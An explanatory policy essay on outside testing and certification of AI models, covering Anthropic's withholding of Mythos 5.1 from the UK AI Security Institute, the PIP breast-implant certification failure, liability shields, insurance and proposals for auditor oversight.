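Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia reported in the Financial Times that Anthropic had not given Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester with a strong reputation, before launching it on 1 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable US organisations did get access.

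Anthropic didn't publicly explain the decision. Jones quotes a company post saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that outside tests by METR were consistent with the company's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. That finding doesn't show how well the model's safeguards resist attack, so it can't replace the test that the UK institute might have run.

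Governments can also block testers' access to models. Three weeks later, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that US officials wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners. It isn't clear whether this policy led to the Mythos decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had changed its mind by 11 October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last, because Britain relies on "someone else's technology".

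Miles Brundage called the episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more overall capacity than its US counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so one missing model didn't amount to a general withdrawal.

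When a report from voluntary testing is missing, a buyer can't easily tell why. The developer may have feared the result, obeyed its government or run out of time. When a client withholds important evidence, financial auditors must say so in the published audit report and may refuse to give an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A hospital could likewise treat Mythos 5.1's resistance to expert attack as unproven, without assuming that the model would have failed.

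### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Certifiers have failed badly in industries with far more experience. In 2010, French authorities discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier acting as a notified body under EU law, had approved PIP's quality system, an approval PIP needed to put the CE mark on its implants.

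TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors never tested an implant or compared PIP's silicone purchases with its production. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the audit could catch errors but was poorly suited to catching fraud. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was also a victim.

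A German patient sued the certifier, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2017, the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role was meant to protect patients, but that national law governs when a careless certifier must compensate them.

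National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim later in 2017 because nobody had established that TÜV Rheinland had seen warning signs. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court ruled that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients, and it sent the case back to a lower court. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

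The PIP rulings help show what people can expect from a certifier, even though PIP was deceptive and a new jailbreak can defeat an honest developer. A certifier whose duty begins only when there are warning signs has little reason to look for them. If the same rule applied to model X, a laboratory that received a report of a universal jailbreak would have to act, while one with no channel for reports might owe nothing. EU lawmakers partly addressed this problem for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

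### Liability and insurance

A developer that may have to pay damages has a reason to defend against attacks that no certifier has tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that model X's developer can spend $4 million a year on better filters and red teaming, and that this would cut the expected harm to other people from $10 million a year to $3 million. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, spending the $4 million saves it an expected $7 million in damages each year.

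Now suppose the law shields any developer with a certificate from liability, and model X already has one. The developer would pay nothing for the harm either way, so it would gain nothing by spending $4 million on better safeguards. A partial shield can have the same effect. If certification defeated half of all claims, the safeguards would save the developer only $3.5 million, which is less than they cost. In both cases, the developer would keep its $4 million and society would lose protection worth $7 million.

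An early draft of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of the bill on 9 September 2026, but Xinhua's summary in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) doesn't mention this defence. A legal presumption that certified developers took care would resemble the EU's presumption of conformity, but it would work against injured people instead of regulators.

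The argument for a liability shield is that companies may avoid outside testing if the results can be used against them in court, and that predictable legal risk encourages investment. A shield could keep much of that benefit even if it covered only the kinds of attack that the laboratory tested, and lapsed once the developer learned of a working jailbreak and failed to act. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers, which would extend to auditors only if it left no gap in liability, so the developer would stay responsible for any weaknesses the auditors find.

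Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a yearly premium. An insurer that fully covered model X's developer would charge about $10 million a year, plus expenses, without the better safeguards, and about $3 million with them. It can offer the discount only if it can tell whether the better safeguards are in place and working, so it has a reason to pay for realistic test attacks and repeat them before each renewal. It also loses money if it is too lenient, unlike a certifier whose client pays for a pass. AIUC's founders use this argument to defend combining certificates with insurance.

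New attacks make such insurance hard to sell. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use chatbots, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. But if all 1,000 chatbots run on model X and one universal jailbreak defeats them all at once, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the hundredth. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive the second. Some insurers already exclude AI-related harm altogether, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to decide which exclusions to allow and to require AI suppliers to carry explicit cover.

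Insurance also does little about the largest harms. If an insurer pays at most $50 million and the developer could pay another $1 billion before going bankrupt, the public would bear the remaining losses, and neither company would have a financial reason to treat a $200 billion disaster as worse than a $2 billion one.

### Who should run the checks?

California has begun to regulate the people and organisations that check AI systems. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out the audits it covers. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a registered auditor won't necessarily test the model by attacking it. The Business Software Alliance,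 a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

OpenAI supported both bills. It also wants Congress to pass national rules for the most advanced systems, including testing standards and independent assessments (The Star, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Shared funding would make assessors less dependent on any single client, since no company could punish a harsh verdict by hiring somebody else. The industry would still be paying, so the body's independence would depend largely on who appoints its board and whether companies can withhold their fees. US financial auditing offers a precedent. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect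 and discipline auditors. Companies must pay for it, but a government agency appoints its members and approves its budget. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators into their offices. A developer could then no longer decide for itself whether outsiders test a model like Mythos 5.1. The government could also block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

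David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because an audit that costs $1 million is 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year, but 10% for one that spends $10 million. Established companies also have the most staff to send to the committees that write the tests, and could favour tests that suit their own products. Limiting the duties to the most capable models, as Amodei and OpenAI propose, would spare most small companies the cost, but it wouldn't stop the leading developers from shaping the tests.

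Civil-society groups also worry about capture, but many want stronger public control as the remedy. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Existing rules offer some support for this concern. Brundage and colleagues compared them and found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act left out harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. An auditor who checked only compliance with those laws could give a clean report to a company whose chatbot was causing serious harm of this kind.

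Others object to checks that the public can't inspect. In September 2026, prominent organisations from the left and the right asked the Trump administration to release the AI security framework it had declined to publish, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without seeing the criteria, people can't tell which attacks a federal review covered or what a model had to do to satisfy it.
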